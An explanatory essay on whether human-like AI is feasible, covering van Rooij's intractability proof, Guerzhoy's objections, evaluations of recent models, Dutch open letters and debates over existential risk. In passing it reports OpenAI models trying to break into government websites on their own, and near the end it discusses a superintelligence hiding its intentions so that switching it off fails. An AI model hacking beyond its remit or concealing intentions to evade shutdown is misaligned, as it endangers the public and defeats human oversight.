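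They call this task AI-by-Learning. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones, and *n* is the greatest length of a situation. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, for which

probability of a human-like behaviour ≥ (human-like behaviours / possible behaviours) + ε

where ε is a small margin. If eight behaviours are possible in some situation and people might choose two of them, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The program has to do slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of *n* grows. If ε is 1/*n*, for example, the program needs 26% when *n* is 100 and 25.1% when *n* is 1,000. The learning method may even fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast either.

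Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the size of the input. When *n* is 300, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs 27 million steps, which a laptop can do in a moment. A method that tries all 2ⁿ possibilities needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI-by-Learning is intractable, so faster computers would hardly help.

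### How the proof works

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. This sounds easy, since the two cases are so different, but van Rooij and colleagues show from a 2022 result by Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that it is intractable. They then argue by contradiction:

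1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were human behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

These steps would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method cannot exist. The argument also depends on the standard assumption that no fast method exists for a large family of difficult problems known as NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

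Van Rooij and colleagues think a human-like AI within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely, and that any system companies produce in the meantime will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because putting the pieces together would also be intractable. Their main concern is their own field, cognitive science, in which some researchers treat chatbots as models of human thought or use them in place of human participants in experiments.

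### Guerzhoy's objection

In its second step, the proof gives the learning method data that have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof fails here, because a method that learns human behaviour need not be able to learn every conceivable pattern.

Human behaviour is highly structured, but the proof uses none of that structure. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, contains almost only legal moves, so a learner can rule out most patterns from the start. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "labelling the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that no network can learn to label those photographs, but networks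 have done so since 2012. It would also show that no network can learn the trivial task of telling bright pictures from dark ones.

Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has emphasised one restriction in the theorem, that a computer must be able to generate the examples efficiently. This is the closest to an answer that Guerzhoy discusses, but the restriction is too weak because it still allows examples scrambled by a cryptographic function, which are easy to generate but look nothing like ordinary human behaviour.

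A defender could reply that people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so human behaviour must contain some patterns that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but doesn't find that failure interesting. Other people couldn't predict the messages either, so an AI that failed to do so could still be as capable as a human. The task might also become much easier if the examples included the steps people write down along the way.

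A later paper, Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language, so if no physical process can do this in a reasonable time, our existence was an exponentially unlikely accident. This counts against the wider conclusion that making a human-level mind is infeasible by any route. It doesn't refute the theorem, because evolution did not learn by collecting samples of human behaviour.

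The theorem's low bar also makes it easier to compare with practice. Language models read passages of many thousands of words and predict the next word far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems look human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously. That is often true, but such tests would support the theorem only if the models did no better than random guessing.

Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the paper's headline claim. The paper still proves that no fast method can learn every pattern, but computer scientists had long accepted that. Guerzhoy says the objection does not show that AGI is possible, and present methods could still fail for some other reason.

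### A proof and a staff test from November 2026

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Like van Rooij's theorem, it belongs to complexity theory. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent, which has a plus sign in place of the minus, is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for calculating the determinants of large tables. The new proofs show that permanents have no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications, as Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both companies also published versions that a computer program can check line by line.

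Human experts had worked on the problem for more than four decades, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems are decoys that only seem able to reason. But it does not contradict the theorem, which is about behaving like a person, because a system can solve a problem in a way no person would. It also does not show whether the assumption about NP-hard problems that the theorem needs is true.

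A larger limitation of the Radboud argument as a reply to the campaigners is that an AI does not have to be human-like to be dangerous. It needs abilities such as planning, hacking and persuasion, and it can acquire some of them without imitating people. Developers can reward a model whenever a computer confirms that its proof is valid or its program works, which is different from the training Dr. Ingenia attempts. Even if someone proved that AI will never resemble people, most of the case for existential risk would therefore remain.

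Mathematics is also unusual because a machine can check the answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own office and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

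This is good evidence that AGI did not exist in November 2026. It also supports van Rooij's complaint about superficial tests, because GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks but scored 17 points lower on the office tasks. But it is poor evidence that AGI is impossible, since GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65% and a single round of tests at one organisation cannot show whether the next models will close the gap.

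### The open letters of 2025

The claim that AGI talk serves companies is easier to support. Van Rooij and colleagues list "AI-as-marketing" among the meanings of "AI", because the label helps to sell technology and attract funding. Some of them repeated this criticism in a June 2025 open letter to Dutch universities, which opposed the uncritical adoption of AI in teaching and research. Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025) give the reasons in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. They compare AI with tobacco and combustion engines, which society also adopted uncritically, and want universities to counter the industry's marketing and protect critical thinking and academic freedom. They also object that software companies, without asking staff, add chatbots to programs staff already use.

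In a second letter, dated 12 December 2025 and titled *Thoughtfully Shaping Our Digital Future*, Zaga, Guest and colleagues (2025) addressed the parties forming a government and the outgoing cabinet. Roel Dobbe, van Rooij and a researcher at the Rathenau Instituut also signed it. The signatories wrote as the coalition for "careful and caring" digitalisation, which criticised the cabinet's national vision a year later.

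They objected to three plans for investing in AI, including one called the AI Delta Plan. They wrote that these plans often rest on assumptions without scientific evidence and would change the law on dismissal, remove intellectual property rights and speed up licences for private interests. Investors would receive the returns, while society, including Dutch pension funds, might carry the losses. They also mentioned the badly paid people who label data and moderate content, and the electricity, water and land that data centres need.

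Most of the recommendations do not depend on whether AGI is near. Zaga and colleagues want politicians to start with a problem rather than a technology that needs funding, and to have scientists evaluate claims about AI before spending public money on it. They also want a public AI council that includes civil society, a broader version of the expert council that MPs had requested that September.

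A scientific check on claims would be useful. Given the gap between models' results on Epoch AI's benchmark index and on its office tasks, a ministry that bought a model because of its benchmark scores might be disappointed. The letter's own claims are less well supported. It attributes unprecedented harm in the childcare benefits scandal to automated processes but omits the repayment rule that caused most of it. It also states that AI models have no genuine understanding of people or the world, without specifying a test that would settle this.

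Companies do gain from talk of AGI, because investors pay more for a business that might soon automate most work than for one that sells a writing aid. That is a reason to check what the companies say, but not evidence that it is false. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a commercial interest in publicising the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, but anyone with the right software can check those proofs without trusting either company. Predictions about AGI cannot be checked this way, so the sceptics have more reason to object to them.

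The letter and the campaigners' arguments have more in common than either side usually admits. Zaga and colleagues complain that talk of a "race" and of "inevitable" technology rushes governments into bad decisions. PauseAI says that a race is driving the companies and that governments can stop it. But Van Rooij expects the companies to fail to build AGI, while PauseAI fears they will succeed.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

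Van Heezik's 2023 article in *De Groene Amsterdammer* bases the distraction argument mainly on events in Britain. Before the summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak quoted the statement on extinction risk, promised an institute to study the dangers of AI and said Britain would not rush to regulate. Meanwhile, the EU was finishing a law with binding rules. Trade unions and human rights organisations complained that the summit had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Van Heezik also describes how OpenAI lobbied to keep ChatGPT out of the strictest category of the EU's law while Sam Altman was discussing the dangers of AI with politicians.

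Dobbe called the British approach "safety washing", meaning a show of concern about safety that leaves business free to do as it likes. He wanted independent teams from many disciplines to study every kind of AI risk, because he thought computer scientists with ties to the companies would define the problem too narrowly. He also said there was no scientific evidence for the high estimates of extinction risk that some AI developers give in surveys.

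Joep Meindertsma asked how much this lack of evidence matters when the possible consequences are so serious. He thought it was enough that people could imagine how such a disaster might happen. This is a reasonable argument for research, which is fairly cheap, but a weak one for a worldwide halt, because people can imagine many disasters. Dobbe's standard is also problematic, because nobody can collect statistics on human extinction, so the evidence has to come from experiments, smaller incidents and reasoning about future systems.

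Britain is a good example of a government using talk of distant danger to look responsible. But that talk may not have caused the lack of regulation, because Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted AI companies to settle in Britain and might have avoided strict rules anyway. He also adopted only part of the campaigners' message, since PauseAI was demanding much tougher rules than the EU's.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the argument into a more exact form. It says that extinction talk has four effects, and that these effects distract people from real harms. They answer each one:

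| Alleged effect | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry |
| Technology executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | They were already powerful, and industries such as tobacco have usually played risks down |
| Companies direct the debate towards future risks | Google took an image generator offline because of its present errors, and warnings of extinction invite regulation |
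| Politicians make laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The tobacco comparison, which the sceptics also use, is awkward for them because tobacco companies denied that their product was deadly. An AI company that says its product might kill everyone is doing something different, even if it hopes to seem powerful or responsible by saying so.

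Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field were still receiving money. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Nearly all their examples are American, and co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper did pass peer review, and it appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, because the two sets of risks sometimes need different measures. For instance, removing bias from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

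Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument by showing news headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for a member of parliament's time or a foundation's budget, which, unlike worry, are limited.

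Discussion of extinction risk has not visibly displaced other subjects in the Netherlands. The House and the cabinet's advisers still deal mostly with more immediate problems, and the donations to campaigners are not evidence that anyone else lost funding.

The quarrel itself may have done more harm, because the people who most wanted regulation lost a chance to ask for it together when Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom refused to sign the 2023 petition.

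The division between present and future harm has also changed. Meindertsma told van Heezik that he preferred the term "catastrophic risks", which also covers his fear of criminals hacking with AI. Such hacking was a prediction in 2023, but OpenAI's models have since tried to break into American government websites on their own. A regulator can investigate such an incident without deciding whether to classify it as a present harm or a future risk.

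### Human error and the off switch

Other critics think people are the real danger. They argue that a careless developer, a badly informed minister or a terrorist can do great damage with ordinary AI, so governments should deal with carelessness and malice, which they have good reason to do anyway. These critics think research into superintelligence adds little.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that guarding against human failings would prevent many disasters, but they see no reason to do only that. Several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. A critic could call this lack of coordination a human failing too, but if every technological disaster counts as human error, telling people to prevent human error gives them no guidance. They would still have to study the possible disasters to know which errors matter most.

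Some people argue, more optimistically, that there will be many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse. Others argue that a superintelligence would protect humanity because it would need people to supply its electricity and chips.

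These safeguards look weakest once a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could hide its intentions until it no longer needed people. Swoboda and colleagues therefore doubt that cutting its resources or switching it off would work reliably. It is safer to act before anyone builds it, and they point out that the 2023 pause letter applied this principle.

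Pinker's advice is close to what PauseAI demands, but he offers it as a reason not to worry. The advice would be simple to follow if one person owned all the computers, but it is much harder to follow when companies are racing each other.
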